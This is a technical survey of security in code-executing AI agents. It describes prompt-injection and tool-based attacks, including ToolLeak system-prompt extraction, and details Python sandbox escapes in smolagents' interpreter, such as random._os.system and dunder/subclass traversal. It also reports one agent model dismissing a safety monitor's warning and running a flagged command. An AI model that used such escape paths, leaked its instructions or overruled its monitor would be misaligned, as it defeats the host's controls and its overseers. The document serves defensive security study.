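| Attacker can obtain all the invoice records, with send_email available | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with only send_reminder available | No | Yes | No |
| Attacker can obtain the database password | No | Yes | No |
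| Attacker can delete the invoice archive | No | Yes | No |

These outcomes belong to different entries in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of critical risks from the security organisation OWASP (2025). The program that reads the password falls under ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as agents generating or executing unsafe code or commands "without proper isolation or review". The comment's influence over the model is ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, and emailing the records with a permitted tool is ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation. An agent limited to structured calls to two narrow tools is still exposed to ASI01 and ASI02 but has little exposure to ASI05.

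### What moves when JavaScript replaces individual calls

Dunkel examines how adopting code actions affects an organisation's existing controls. DADL is a file format for describing web services to agents, and its public registry covers 1,833 tools. As with Cloudflare's server, the agent receives only two tools, "search" and "execute", and reaches the rest by writing JavaScript. Dunkel advocates this design but also describes its drawbacks.

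Inspection is the first control that executable code affects. When an agent calls tools individually through MCP, each call has a fixed schema, and a gateway between the agent and the tool can check the call against it without running anything. In DADL's design, a gateway outside the runtime receives only JavaScript, so inspection has to move into the runtime that executes the code and becomes code analysis.

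Approval and audit both depend on knowing which tool an agent calls and with what arguments. When the agent writes code, an approval prompt designed to show one named tool and its arguments must show a short program instead. A monitoring system records only a series of "execute" calls until someone adapts it to log the calls inside each program. A client that can grant or withhold only "search" and "execute" also can't enforce per-tool permissions, such as allowing list_invoices while refusing send_email.

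Dunkel addresses this by checking each inner call. The author of a DADL file can label each tool as read, write, admin or dangerous. The runtime parses the JavaScript to identify the tool calls, compares each call's label with the user's role before sending the request, and records the result. Labelling a stored workflow "read" doesn't exempt a dangerous call inside it, because the runtime checks that call separately. Dunkel argues that allowlists of access levels must replace allowlists of tool names.

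This restores a policy check inside the program, but the check is coarser than P(t, a). In the invoice task, list_invoices would be a read tool and send_email a write tool. An employee allowed to use both could be tricked into emailing the records to the attacker, and every check would pass. A stricter runtime could also check the arguments, but DADL leaves that to whoever writes the policy.

The scheme also depends on confining the program. The runtime blocks file access, imports, direct network requests and functions that turn text into code, and limits the running time and number of tool calls. Without those restrictions, a program could contact a web service directly and skip the check. Dunkel offers no security proof for the sandbox and lists its strength against hostile code as an open question.

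### What structured calls leave exposed

Structured calls also have weaknesses, some of which don't involve code. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates one, called ToolLeak, in attacks on six widely used coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. The attacker offers the agent a tool with a required argument, and describes that argument as the agent's system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer gave the model. Models that refuse a direct request for these instructions often supply them as the argument. The host then sends the completed call to the attacker's server.

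Xie and colleagues compared ToolLeak with nine other extraction methods on 25 combinations of agent and model, and ToolLeak recovered the most text on 18. On five of the other seven, no method recovered anything, and four of those five used GPT-5. The real prompts are secret, so the researchers scored each method's best of ten attempts against all the text that any method had recovered. They also simulated the six agents using previously leaked prompts. In these simulations, ToolLeak's extracted text had an average similarity to the original of 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the agent, while no other method exceeded 0.70.

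This attack exposed the developers' instructions, not users' data, but an attacker could use any free-text argument to extract whatever is in the model's context. Schema validation doesn't prevent this, because the field is supposed to contain text. Code actions have the same weakness wherever a program passes text to an outside tool.

Tools can also be unsafe. The policy checks a tool call's name and arguments, but the call's effect depends on the tool's code. If list_invoices accepted a customer's name and pasted it into a database query, a carefully chosen name could change what the query does. Dunkel cites an audit by Radosevich and Halloran that demonstrated leaked credentials and command injection, a flaw of this kind, in widely deployed MCP servers. A tool's code usually has ambient authority too, but unlike an attacker who can choose the program, one who can choose only the arguments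 needs a flaw in the code to exploit that authority.

A checkpoint also doesn't help if whoever approves the call has too little information. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) tested several coding assistants with malicious tools. Once the user approved, Cursor let the tools read sensitive files without warning the user of the risk. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue blocked the same attack because the model they used, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused.

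The policy itself may be too broad. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) tested coding agents that encountered injected instructions during repairs. Under ambient authority or either of two policies that applied to every agent alike, the agents carried out the attacker's action in 33 to 47 of 75 runs. When each agent received only the permissions its own part of the task required, they did so in 3 of 75. The narrower permissions didn't prevent agents from misusing the access they had, or control the further effects of permitted commands.

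#### Tools that run commands

Most coding agents have a structured tool that runs shell commands, which removes the difference between the designs. In the second part of their study, Xie and colleagues used an attacker's tool whose description led the model to call it. The tool's result then contained instructions to download and run a script with the agent's own command tool. On the first set of agent releases, this worked in at least 80% of attempts for 15 of the 25 combinations, and in at least one in ten attempts for every combination. The attacker ended up running code on the developer's machine even though each step was a structured call to an approved tool.

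Results on newer releases vary widely. The attack failed every time on a later version of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and succeeded every time on Cline, Windsurf and Trae with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Xie and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to stronger refusals in newer Claude models, but more of it to a design change in Claude Code and Cursor, which no longer put every tool's full description in the prompt. In one attack on the older Claude Code, a second model correctly flagged the command as unsafe, but the main model treated the warning as a false alarm and ran the command anyway, so a policy check protects the host only if the model cannot overrule it.

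#### An advantage of code

Code also has an advantage over structured calls when a task involves a lot of untrusted text, because a program can keep that text away from the model, as it does with the customers' comments. A developer using structured calls could get the same protection by having list_invoices leave out the comments, but would have to anticipate the problem for each tool.

### Attacks tested on both formats

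Two studies from 2026 ran the same attacks on both designs, but only one reports numbers. That study, *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026), is a small pilot by an independent researcher. Rai built a simulated company with 42 tools, gave the tools to an agent based on the open model Qwen3.8-27B, and planted hostile instructions in the tools' results. The attacks succeeded in 14.8% of 108 runs with JSON calls and in 9.3% of 108 runs with code.

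The difference is six runs, which Rai considers within noise. The runs covered only six tasks, and only one style of hostile text ever worked. Rai also judged success by the state of the simulated company, so the test could detect misuse of the company's tools but not whether a program had read the host's files. The test suggests that code doesn't make a model much easier to mislead, but provides no evidence about ambient authority.

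In a third set-up, which also used code, a small model first selected the tools for each task, about 2.4 on average. No attack succeeded, mainly because the tool the attacker needed was usually missing. That result supports narrowing E whichever format the agent uses. However, the selecting model can also be manipulated. In a separate test, Rai added a malicious tool with an instruction in its description to always choose it, and a general-purpose model acting as the selector chose it in all 39 tasks.

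The comparison by Felendler and colleagues is more alarming but harder to interpret. They identified 16 classes of attack on agents that use code and tried four attacks on a small database system using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but they report no success rates. They list two of the attacks as affecting both designs. In one, instructions in a file's description reversed the meaning of a query. In the other, a misleading tool description sent the agent into endless retries. They list the other two as affecting only code. In one, a tool returned the wrong person's passkey, so the agent looked up that person's access rights. In the other, an error message told the agent to create an administrator account, and the agent's next program did so.

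The last two attacks are probably not specific to code. An agent making structured calls would also copy a wrong passkey into its next query. It would also receive the error message as text, and could respond by calling the same account-creation tool. Felendler and colleagues argue that the traditional design treats errors as feedback that can't execute, but the error didn't execute in the code design either; the model read it and wrote a new program. The result may be due more to their agent's automatic retries than to its use of code.

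All four attacks worked through tools the agent was allowed to use, and none required a sandbox escape, so Felendler and colleagues are right that a sandbox alone is not enough. They analysed only in theory how code might cross file boundaries, exhaust resources or break out of isolation. In an older benchmark, *RedCode* (2024), CodeAct agents were the least cautious of three kinds of agent when given risky tasks. The benchmark compared agents built to run code, so it measures caution rather than the effect of the action format.

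The clearest demonstration of ambient authority is in *Autonomous AI Agents* (Williams, 2025), a post for the security consultancy NCC Group. Williams gave a smolagents CodeAgent no tools but let it import the same libraries as an example in Hugging Face's course on agents. These included pandas and numpy, common data packages that can also read and write files. When asked to use only the permitted libraries, the model wrote programs that read source files from the disk and created a new file, though not every time.

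This agent had no tool calls for a policy to check, so it reached everything through ambient authority. Every import was on the allowlist, so it didn't need to exploit a flaw in the interpreter. Williams typed the requests directly rather than hiding them in data, so the test shows what such a program can reach but doesn't measure how often an outsider could induce a model to write one. Williams recommends keeping the interpreter's default list of imports, using generated code only for logic, calculation, text handling and calls to tools or other agents, and writing specific, constrained tools for everything else.

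## How a restricted Python interpreter tries to contain agent code

Williams's agent ran its programs in LocalPythonExecutor, the default interpreter in smolagents. This restricted interpreter runs code inside the host process but blocks some Python operations. Only these restrictions keep the program from using the host's ambient authority. Other frameworks, such as CAMEL, have similar interpreters. According to CAMEL-AI's *InternalPythonInterpreter*, the code for CAMEL's interpreter derives from one that Hugging Face released in 2023.

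### From program text to syntax tree

Python normally compiles a program into low-level instructions called bytecode and runs them without checking whether the program's actions should be allowed. LocalPythonExecutor instead uses Python's parser to turn the program's text into an abstract syntax tree, a data structure in which each node represents one element of the program, such as an assignment, a function call or a number. An evaluator written by the smolagents developers then walks through the tree and executes the code "operation by operation", as described in Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*.

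Take a program that converts 41 days into whole weeks, rounding up:

```python
import math
weeks = math.ceil(41 / 7)
print(weeks)
```

The parser turns the second line into this tree:

```
Assign
├─ target: Name "weeks"
└─ value: Call
   ├─ function: Attribute "ceil"
   │  └─ Name "math"
   └─ argument: BinOp "/"
      ├─ Constant 41
      └─ Constant 7
```

The evaluator starts with the import on the first line. It checks that math is on its list of permitted modules, loads the module, and stores it in a dictionary that holds the program's variables. On the second line it must compute the value before storing it, so it goes down the tree to the call. It looks up math in the dictionary, fetches the ceil function, divides 41 by 7, and passes the result to ceil, which returns 6. It then stores 6 under the name weeks. On the third line it adds "6" to the printed output. The dictionary persists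 between actions, so the model's next program can use weeks.

The evaluator has a separate handler for each type of node it supports, and it raises an error if the tree contains any other type. According to the release notes, smolagents did not support even "pass", Python's statement for doing nothing, until version 1.3.0, two weeks after the launch. An earlier interpreter in Transformers, another Hugging Face library, rejected "while" loops, as Awillia91 reported in the forum thread *Agents Notebook*.

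This is an allowlist for grammar, so if Python gains a new kind of statement, agents can't use it until someone writes a handler. But a harmful program can use ordinary grammar. The same imports, attributes and calls could delete a file if the module were os, Python's interface to the operating system, instead of math. The evaluator also controls only the call to ceil, because the function itself runs as ordinary Python code. The remaining checks therefore mostly restrict which modules and functions a program can obtain.

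### The checks and their dates

An early version of Hugging Face's guide describes three of the checks below, and the developers added the others later. The release dates come from PyPI, Python's public package index, except those for 2026, which come from piwheels, another package index.

| Check | What it is meant to stop | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of unknown node types | Language features that nobody has reviewed | Early documentation |
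| Allowlist of imports | Loading modules that reach files, the network or other programs | Early documentation |
| Limit on operations | Endless loops | Early documentation |
| Built-in functions only if added as tools | Running code or opening files without an import | 1.5.0, 24 January 2025 |
| Inspection of returned values | Indirect access to forbidden modules and functions | 1.10.0, 5 March 2025; widened in 1.11.0, 14 March 2025 |
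| Ban on double-underscore attributes | Access to Python's internals through ordinary objects | 1.11.0, 14 March 2025; calls blocked in 1.21.0, 7 August 2025 |
| Limit on running time | Slow or stuck programs | By 1.26.0, 29 May 2026 |

#### Imports

By default, a program can import 11 modules: collections, datetime, itertools, math, queue, random, re, stat, statistics, time and unicodedata. They cover arithmetic, dates, text and data structures, and none is designed to open files or network connections. A developer can authorise more modules and, since version 1.3.0, can use an asterisk to authorise all of them.

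The rule is harder to apply to packages with subpackages, because authorising numpy leaves open whether a program may also import numpy.random. Version 1.4.1 fixed a vulnerability in how the interpreter handled subpackages, and 1.11.0 forbade every module that wasn't on the allowlist. According to the notes for version 1.13.0, the team debated requiring developers to list each subpackage, which was safer, but chose to permit all subpackages except those on a blocklist because this was "much more practical". The protection therefore depends on someone having identified every dangerous subpackage.

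#### Built-in functions

Python's built-in functions are available without an import. Most are harmless, like len, but open gives access to files, and eval and exec run text as code. Python's ordinary interpreter would run that text without the evaluator's checks. Snyk's security advisory *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting smolagents package* (2025) reports that releases before 1.5.0 restricted only eval, exec and compile, a related function. Since version 1.5.0, a program can call a built-in function only if someone has added it to the agent's tools.

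#### Operations and time

The evaluator stops a "while" loop after one million passes. According to a developer's wrapper for the interpreter, published on Hugging Face, the limit on all operations is ten million, and the version it wraps has no time limit. By version 1.26.0, the interpreter had a time limit and by default cut off printed output at 50,000 characters, according to Hugging Face's *Python code executors*.

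Counting operations works for loops in the model's program but not for work inside a single operation. For example, 9 ** 9 ** 9 (nine to the power of nine to the power of nine) contains only three numbers and two operators, but the answer has about 370 million digits. The limits don't cover disk space either. Hugging Face gives the example of a program that uses Pillow, an authorised image library, to save 10,000 pictures. (As printed, the code would overwrite a single file 10,000 times, because it lacks the "f" that would number the file names, but the point stands.)

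### Why Python is hard to restrict

A list of permitted imports would be much stronger if modules and objects were isolated from each other, but in Python they are connected.

#### Modules lead to other modules

The `random` module, which is on the default list of allowed imports, imports `os` under the name `_os`. A program that has imported `random` can therefore run a shell command by calling `random._os.system`. The import rule doesn't block this because the program never imports `os` itself, and the double-underscore rule doesn't apply because `_os` has only one underscore.

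The interpreter inspects returned values, so it can catch a forbidden object whatever route the program took to obtain it. For example, if a program reaches the os module through random._os, the interpreter stops with the error "Forbidden access to module: os". According to Hugging Face's announcement, the interpreter allows ordinary values such as numbers, strings and lists, and blocks os.system, subprocess, exec and shutil, among other things.

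This inspection is a good idea, but it works only for objects on the list and only where the evaluator applies it. Nine days after the first release with this feature, version 1.11.0 corrected a typo in the list of dangerous functions and repaired the check for os.system. That release was also supposed to apply the inspection to every evaluation, yet Miggo's *CVE 2025 5120* describes a later patch that extended it to results from certain function calls. The inspection also doesn't cover what an authorised library does internally. If a pandas function read the host's source code into a table, the inspection would allow the result because a table is an ordinary value in data analysis.

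#### Objects lead to classes

Every Python object has a link to its class, and every class has links to related classes. Python gives these links names that start and end with two underscores, such as \_\_class\_\_. Programmers call them "dunder" names. Even an empty tuple, one of the simplest objects in the language, leads a long way:

```python
().__class__                            # the class "tuple"
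().__class__.__base__                   # "object", the ancestor of all classes
().__class__.__base__.__subclasses__()  # classes derived directly from "object"
```

The last line returns a long list of classes, many from modules that the program never imported. A method written in Python has an attribute called \_\_globals\_\_, which holds all the global names of the module that defined it. If a listed class comes from os, the program can use its methods to reach the functions of os. The agent's own tools have the same attribute. If send_email is an ordinary Python function, its \_\_globals\_\_ may include an access key that the developer stored in the same file.

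Banning dunder attributes blocks these steps when they appear in the program's text, but Python's getattr function can also look up an attribute by a name given as a string, which the program can assemble while it runs. The tree then contains a function call and some text but no attribute node for the evaluator to refuse. The format method for strings can also read attributes named in its template. An interpreter has to handle each such feature separately. Miggo lists getattr, which smolagents offered to programs as a tool, as part of one vulnerability. NVD's *CVE-2025-9959 Detail* attributes another to incomplete checking of dunder attributes.

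#### Operators run methods

Much of Python's syntax calls methods implicitly. To add two objects, Python looks for a method called \_\_add\_\_, and to turn an object into text, it calls \_\_str\_\_. A program can define its own versions of these methods in a class. Python then runs that code whenever it performs the operation on an object of that class, without an explicit call in the program.

The host can accidentally run a method that the model wrote, for example by converting an object to text for a log entry. Snyk lists an attack on LocalPythonExecutor that starts with a malicious \_\_str\_\_ method. To prevent such attacks, the developers have to consider how Python, the libraries and the host will later use each object that a program can create.

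#### The program shares the host's process

All these paths matter because the evaluator works with Python's real objects. In the three-line program, math is Python's own module and 6 is an ordinary Python integer. Some interpreters written outside Python keep the program's values in their own format, with no links back to the host, but LocalPythonExecutor does not. A program that gets past the checks and obtains os has all the host's permissions, because there is no second barrier inside the process.

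### Earlier attempts to restrict Python

Python once had this kind of protection built in. An early Python manual describes "restricted execution", which was meant for programs such as Grail, a web browser that ran small Python programs from any website. Trusted code put the untrusted program in a "padded cell" and decided which functions it could use. According to the manual, restricted code couldn't read func_globals, the older name for \_\_globals\_\_, so the developers already knew about some of the paths above.

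Python 2.3 disabled rexec, the module that set up these cells, along with a companion module called Bastion, because of what Python's *Restricted Execution* calls "various known and not readily fixable security holes". Python 3 removed rexec altogether, according to Python's *rexec*.

#### pysandbox

Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, made another attempt with pysandbox, first released in June 2010. It used an allowlist for built-in functions and a blocklist for objects' attributes (Stinner, *Python jails*, 2011). In *The pysandbox project is broken* (2013), Stinner gave up on the design and described how it had failed.

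The first vulnerability appeared three months after the release. A program could modify the dictionary of built-in functions and so tamper with the sandbox's protections. Stinner blocked the usual ways of deleting dictionary entries, but someone then changed the dictionary through its \_\_init\_\_ method. Stinner later removed the time limit because it didn't work on heavy computations in functions written in C, the language of the standard Python interpreter.

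In 2013, a security challenge exposed two more holes in less than a day. One used compile, which turns text into bytecode and doesn't normally read files. The attacker gave it faulty code and the name of a file. Python's syntax error message then included a line from that file, so an attacker could repeat this to read the whole file. The other used Python's "with" statement, which can pass a record of an error to a method that the program defines. That record led back to the trusted code that had started the program, and from there to its global names. The attributes along that path, tb_frame, f_back and f_globals, have no double underscores, so banning dunder names alone would not have stopped the attack.

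Stinner gave two reasons for abandoning pysandbox. First, its security depended on the whole Python core, including more than 126,000 lines of C in two directories alone, and "a single bug is enough" to escape. Restricting what a program can see does little to reduce the amount of code involved. The text type alone amounts to about 20,000 lines, as Stinner points out in a 2016 message that D'Aprano quotes in *Challenge* (2016). Second, each fix made the sandbox less useful. By the end, programs couldn't delete a dictionary entry in the ordinary way, and Stinner thought pysandbox impractical for anything much more complex than evaluating "1+(2*3)".

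Stinner advised putting the entire Python process inside an external sandbox. The warning on pysandbox's project page gives the same advice: "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite". Nick Coghlan, another core developer, agreed in a reply on the same mailing list (Coghlan, 2013). Coghlan expressed trust only in platform-level mechanisms such as SELinux, which lets Linux restrict what a process can do, and even that trust was limited. Coghlan added that even Lua, a much smaller language, is hard to secure inside a host process.

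Most of Stinner's first objection also applies to LocalPythonExecutor, because the programs it runs still use Python's own strings, dictionaries and library functions. However, smolagents has more places to refuse an operation than pysandbox did, because it can check every node of a program's syntax tree, while pysandbox let Python's own interpreter run the program.

#### RestrictedPython

RestrictedPython defines a subset of Python for programs that run inside a larger application. It has lasted because its developers promise less than a full sandbox, and they still maintain it. Its documentation describes it as "not a sandbox system or a secured environment".

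RestrictedPython also examines the program's text, but it does so when compiling the program instead of walking through the syntax tree on each run. According to the project's account of its design, it replaces Python's compile function with a version that accepts only a permitted subset of the language, and Python's ordinary interpreter then runs the resulting bytecode. This alone would leave every library available, so the developer must also supply limited built-in functions and guarded versions of operations such as reading an attribute or importing a module.

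The security policy therefore comes from the application. Plone is a system for managing websites, and its *Sandboxing and RestrictedPython* describes one such policy. When someone adds a script through the site's management interface, Plone limits the language and checks every function call against a security manager. Code that developers install as an add-on runs without these restrictions.

### The case for a restricted interpreter

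The main attraction is convenience. A developer can install smolagents and run a code agent immediately, without setting up a container or opening an account with a remote service. Ecosyste.ms' *Safe Local Python Executor* lists a tool that offers LocalPythonExecutor to other agents and promotes it as needing neither Docker, a common container system, nor a virtual machine. The developer also doesn't have to start a separate environment before each task, though this saves less time now that Hugging Face supports Blaxel, a remote service whose virtual machines resume from hibernation in under 25 milliseconds.

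Running in the same process creates the security problem, but it also makes data and credentials easier to share. A local program can pass an image or a table directly to a tool, while smolagents' remote executors have to convert values into a format such as JSON and back. In the basic remote set-up of April 2025, Hugging Face didn't send the host's secrets to the sandbox, so a program there couldn't call other agents that needed them to reach a model.

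The interpreter also protects against mistakes. Hugging Face reports seeing models try to run potentially dangerous code while attempting to help. If a model imports os to tidy up files it shouldn't touch, the evaluator blocks the import and returns an error listing the modules the program may import, so the model can try another approach on its next turn. The evaluator also stops accidental endless loops with an error.

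Gaps in the interpreter's checks matter less against a model's mistakes than against an attacker. A model that makes a mistake will usually take the obvious route, such as "import os", which the interpreter blocks. It is unlikely to reach os by accident through an empty tuple and a list of classes, but an attacker can search for a path that the developers missed.

Hugging Face says it has used the interpreter in many cases without observing any damage. It doesn't give the number of runs or say whether anyone was attacking the agents, so this is weak evidence that the interpreter prevents damage from mistakes and almost no evidence that it stops attacks. The reference for version 1.26.0 calls the interpreter "not a security sandbox" and recommends a remote executor for untrusted code. LocalPythonExecutor is therefore reasonable for experiments with a trusted model and trusted data, but not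 for an agent that may read customers' comments on invoices.

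## How restricted interpreters have been bypassed

LocalPythonExecutor's checks have failed several times since Hugging Face released smolagents. A CVE identifier is a public reference number for a reported security flaw and includes the year the number was registered. A CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how easily it can be exploited and how much harm it could do. Different versions of the scale can give the same flaw different scores.

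In three of the CVEs discussed here, a program bypassed the interpreter's checks. In CVE-2026-2654 and in Williams's test for NCC Group, the checks worked as intended, but the developer had permitted a library that was itself dangerous.

### A permitted module that leads to a forbidden one

When Hugging Face released smolagents 1.14.0 in April 2025, its interpreter already restricted imports to an allowlist and inspected returned values. *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes how attackers could still use permitted modules and functions to run any code on the host.

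Miggo, a security company, worked out the cause from the patch. The evaluator gave programs Python's real attribute-lookup function, getattr, and did not inspect what it returned. Miggo's example uses the warnings module, which Python programs use to report minor problems. This module holds a reference to sys, which keeps a table of every module the process has loaded. A program that obtained sys could find os in that table without importing either module.

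The check worked only if a forbidden module appeared as the result of a step the evaluator inspected. Here, a function call returned the module straight to the program, without inspection. The fix wraps such functions so that the evaluator checks their results first. Hugging Face released it in version 1.17.0 on 27 May 2025, two months before the CVE became public, so developers who updated promptly had the fix before most attackers could read about the flaw.

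The researcher who reported it, superboy-zjc, earned $250 through huntr, a platform that pays for reports of flaws in AI software. huntr's *huggingface / smolagents* lists 23 reports on the library, and only this one earned a payment. The platform closed two other reports of escapes from LocalPythonExecutor as duplicates, which suggests that several people had found the same gaps. It closed a report of escapes in version 1.13.0 as "informative".

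The repair covered the results of function calls, but security still depended on the evaluator detecting dangerous objects. Ten weeks later, Hugging Face had to fix another bypass.

### Another route to the same attribute

Since version 1.11.0, the evaluator had blocked programs from reading dunder attributes directly. Natan Nehorai, a researcher at the software security company JFrog, found that programs could still call dunder methods. One of these is the method Python uses to look up attributes. It takes the attribute's name as text, so a program could use it to read the blocked attributes.

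JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001434277* (2025) describes the resulting vulnerability, CVE-2025-9959. The demonstration program starts from a function that does nothing and follows the path described in the previous section, from an object to its class and then to a long list of other classes. There it finds one that starts other programs on the host. This class belongs to subprocess, a module that the inspection of returned values was supposed to block. The inspection probably did not stop the program because it obtained only the class and never the module.

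JFrog's demonstration used an interpreter with no additional imports and no tools, so a developer who had followed the usual advice to keep permissions narrow would still have been vulnerable.

The evaluator's developers had blocked one way of reading an attribute and left another open. Aikido (2025), a security company that tracks flaws in open-source software, reports that the developers blocked calls to all dunder methods except those on an allowlist in version 1.21.0, released on 7 August 2025. The allowlist contains the method that sets up a new object and two that convert an object to text. An allowlist is stronger than a list of forbidden names because it also blocks methods that nobody has thought about.

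JFrog advised developers not to use the local interpreter at all, even after the fix. It suggested the WebAssembly executor instead, which runs programs in a separate environment.

### Operators and statements that call methods

The new rule applied when a program explicitly called a dunder method, but not when Python called one implicitly to carry out an operation.

In March 2026, a researcher used this gap to escape from a development version of smolagents 1.25.0. Eric-z (2026), in *HuggingFace smolagents 1.25.0.dev0 CWE-693*, reported three variants to VulDB, a vulnerability database, on the same day:

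| What the program uses | What the evaluator fails to check |
|---|---|
| In-place assignment, which changes a value and stores it again in one step | Its own code for reading and writing the attribute, which is separate from the code with the dunder check |
| A "with" statement, which runs one method on entering a block and another on leaving it | Both methods, because the evaluator calls them directly |
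| Conversion of an object to text | What the conversion method does, because that method is on the allowlist |

The attack uses in-place assignment to replace the compiled code of one of the program's own functions. When the program calls that function, Python runs the replacement as ordinary bytecode, without the evaluator. This version still has the dunder check, but applies it in only one of the places where the evaluator reads attributes.

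The other two variants leave the import check working but change the list of permitted imports it uses. Python keeps a record of each paused function's variables, and Eric-z found that a program could reach such a record for the evaluator itself. That record contains the list, so the program could add a forbidden module to it and then import the module normally.

The report on text conversion also shows why an allowlist of method names offers limited protection. Programs often convert objects to text, which is harmless when the objects are ordinary. But the allowlist approves a method by its name, and the program can supply the code that runs under that name.

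The record of variables is probably the more serious problem. The attribute names that lead to it do not start with double underscores, so the dunder rule does not cover them. The 2013 attack on pysandbox used similar names to get from an error to the trusted code's variables. Removing the two text methods from the allowlist would block one of Eric-z's variants, but might leave other ways to reach the record. The evaluator has to block access to the record itself, or avoid keeping its permissions in the same process as the program.

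VulDB (2026) combined the three reports of the flaw under one number, CVE-2026-4963, and treated two of them as duplicates, although they involve different parts of the evaluator. A patch could therefore fix one variant and leave another exploitable.

#### Has Hugging Face fixed it?

No public advisory lists a version that fixes CVE-2026-4963. According to VulDB, Hugging Face did not respond when contacted before publication. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) still listed no solution on 21 May 2026, a week after the release of version 1.25.0.

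The most recent evidence on a specific release comes from Snyk's *smolagents@1.26.0*, which covers the version released on 29 May 2026. It lists a code injection flaw that uses text conversion. The entry gives no CVE number, but the description matches Eric-z's third variant. Snyk lists every version from 1.21.0 onwards as affected and none as fixed. *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), a record that the security company Tenable updated on 26 October, also names no fix.

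Based on the published evidence, developers should treat the flaw as unfixed. A fix could exist without an advisory mentioning it, since advisory databases often lag behind the software.

Developers should also be careful with automatic warnings. GitHub's *GHSA-54FQ-V6X8-244G* (2026) and GitLab's advisory both list 1.25.0.dev0 as the last affected version. Eric-z tested that version, and neither advisory lists the next one as fixed. Python's version numbering places 1.25.0.dev0 before 1.25.0, so a scanner using this range would stop warning a developer who upgraded to the finished release, while one using Snyk's range would continue to warn them.

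### Permitted libraries with dangerous powers

Even if the evaluator had no gaps, a program could still use any library the developer had authorised. Williams's test, published on 28 July 2025, showed how easily a developer can authorise a dangerous one by accident. An example in a Hugging Face course, which more than 100,000 people had joined, permitted pandas and numpy. Williams notes that the example gave no warning about what such packages could do.

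Williams's request suggested likely file names, such as config.py and secrets.py, and ruled out Python's `open()` function, os and other modules that handle files. The model could still read files through the data packages, because loading files into tables is one of their purposes.

The same packages also let the model write files, which can give an attacker as much power as escaping the interpreter. If the agent can overwrite its own source code, an attacker can change that code without defeating the interpreter's checks, and the changes will run with the host's full permissions when the agent next starts.

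#### Is CVE-2026-2654 a flaw or a configuration?

The same problem with network access did receive a CVE. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2654* (2026) describes server-side request forgery in smolagents 1.24.0 and earlier. In this attack, an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses they can't reach directly. An agent inside a company's network could, for example, contact an accounting system that accepts connections only from other company machines. Many cloud servers can also request temporary credentials from an internal address.

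The program sends these requests using `requests`, a popular Python library for contacting web services. The library isn't among the 11 modules that smolagents permits by default, so this kind of attack works only if the developer has authorised the library.

This is arguably a flaw. A developer who permits the library so that an agent can read public exchange rates probably doesn't intend to expose the internal network. The import setting can't limit which addresses the library contacts, so the developer must permit the whole library or none of it. Snyk describes the fault as a failure to filter requests made with authorised modules, and lists no fixed version.

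However, the interpreter worked as the developer had configured it. Any Python program with this library can contact internal addresses, and the import setting came with no guarantee against this. A filter inside the interpreter would also be hard to make reliable. An innocent-looking web address can point to an internal machine or redirect the program to one, and other networking libraries would need their own filters. huntr seems to take a similar view of authorised imports in general, since it closed one report on the subject as spam and another as not applicable.

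CVE-2026-2654 is therefore better understood as a dangerous configuration that an overly coarse setting makes easy to create. Calling it a vulnerability can mislead developers into waiting for a patch, when they can already remove the library and offer a tool that contacts only approved addresses. Hugging Face bears more responsibility for the pandas example, because its course taught developers to use that configuration and few would expect a data package to be a security risk.

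### The same pattern in other projects

Other Python projects have had similar failures. PraisonAI, another agent framework, has a tool that runs generated code in a separate process with a reduced set of built-in functions and checks the program's syntax tree against a list of forbidden attributes. Vulners' *PraisonAI has sandbox escape via exception frame traversal in `execute_code` (subprocess mode)* describes an escape through the record that Python attaches to an error. A similar route defeated pysandbox in 2013.

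PraisonAI's separate process did not solve the problem because, unless the operating system restricts it, a new process can usually open the same files and network connections as the one that started it.

The asteval library, which evaluates Python expressions inside a larger program, had a check much like the one in smolagents. It refused dunder names and a list of other dangerous attributes. Miggo's *GHSA-vp47-9734-prjw* explains that a program could bypass the check because the objects representing the program's own functions exposed internal data. As in smolagents, the developers had restricted Python's well-known internal attributes but overlooked some that belonged to their own interpreter.

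Two better-known agent frameworks have also had security fixes bypassed. LangChain's program-aided chain asked a model to solve a problem by writing a short program, which the chain then ran. After developers fixed a code execution flaw in the chain (CVE-2023-36258), a program could still load modules through a built-in function that the new check did not prohibit (CVE-2023-44467). In LlamaIndex, CVE-2024-3098 is a way around the restrictions in the safe_eval function, and it bypasses the earlier fix for CVE-2023-39662.

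The projects in these cases used different combinations of reduced built-ins, forbidden names and syntax checks. Attackers bypassed them by following references between Python objects or by using a function that a check had missed. This suggests that the problem isn't specific to one team's mistakes. The cases don't show how often restricted interpreters fail, because advisories aren't published for attacks that don't work.

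### How severe are the flaws?

The published severity scores for CVE-2026-4963 range from 2.1 to 10. The lowest appears in *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, and the highest appears in Tenable's record. The scores differ partly because they use different versions of the scale, but the scorers also disagree about the flaw itself.

| Scorer | CVSS version 2 | CVSS version 3 | CVSS version 4 |
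|---|---|---|---|
| VulDB | 7.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| INCIBE | 7.5 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| Tenable | 7.5 | 10 | 5.3 |

INCIBE's score of 2.1 is probably VulDB's assessment, lowered because the only known exploit is a proof of concept. Version 4 of the scale allows this adjustment, which would also explain GitHub's rating of "low". The 5.3 is the score without the adjustment.

VulDB's score of 6.3 and Tenable's score of 10 are based on different assumptions about the attack. VulDB assumes that it needs some action by a user, that its effects stay within the vulnerable component's own authority, and that it does limited harm to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Tenable's score is based on the opposite assumption on each point. Tenable credits NVD among its sources, and NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* notes that the score from NIST, the agency that runs NVD, doesn't match VulDB's, so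 the 10 probably comes from NIST.

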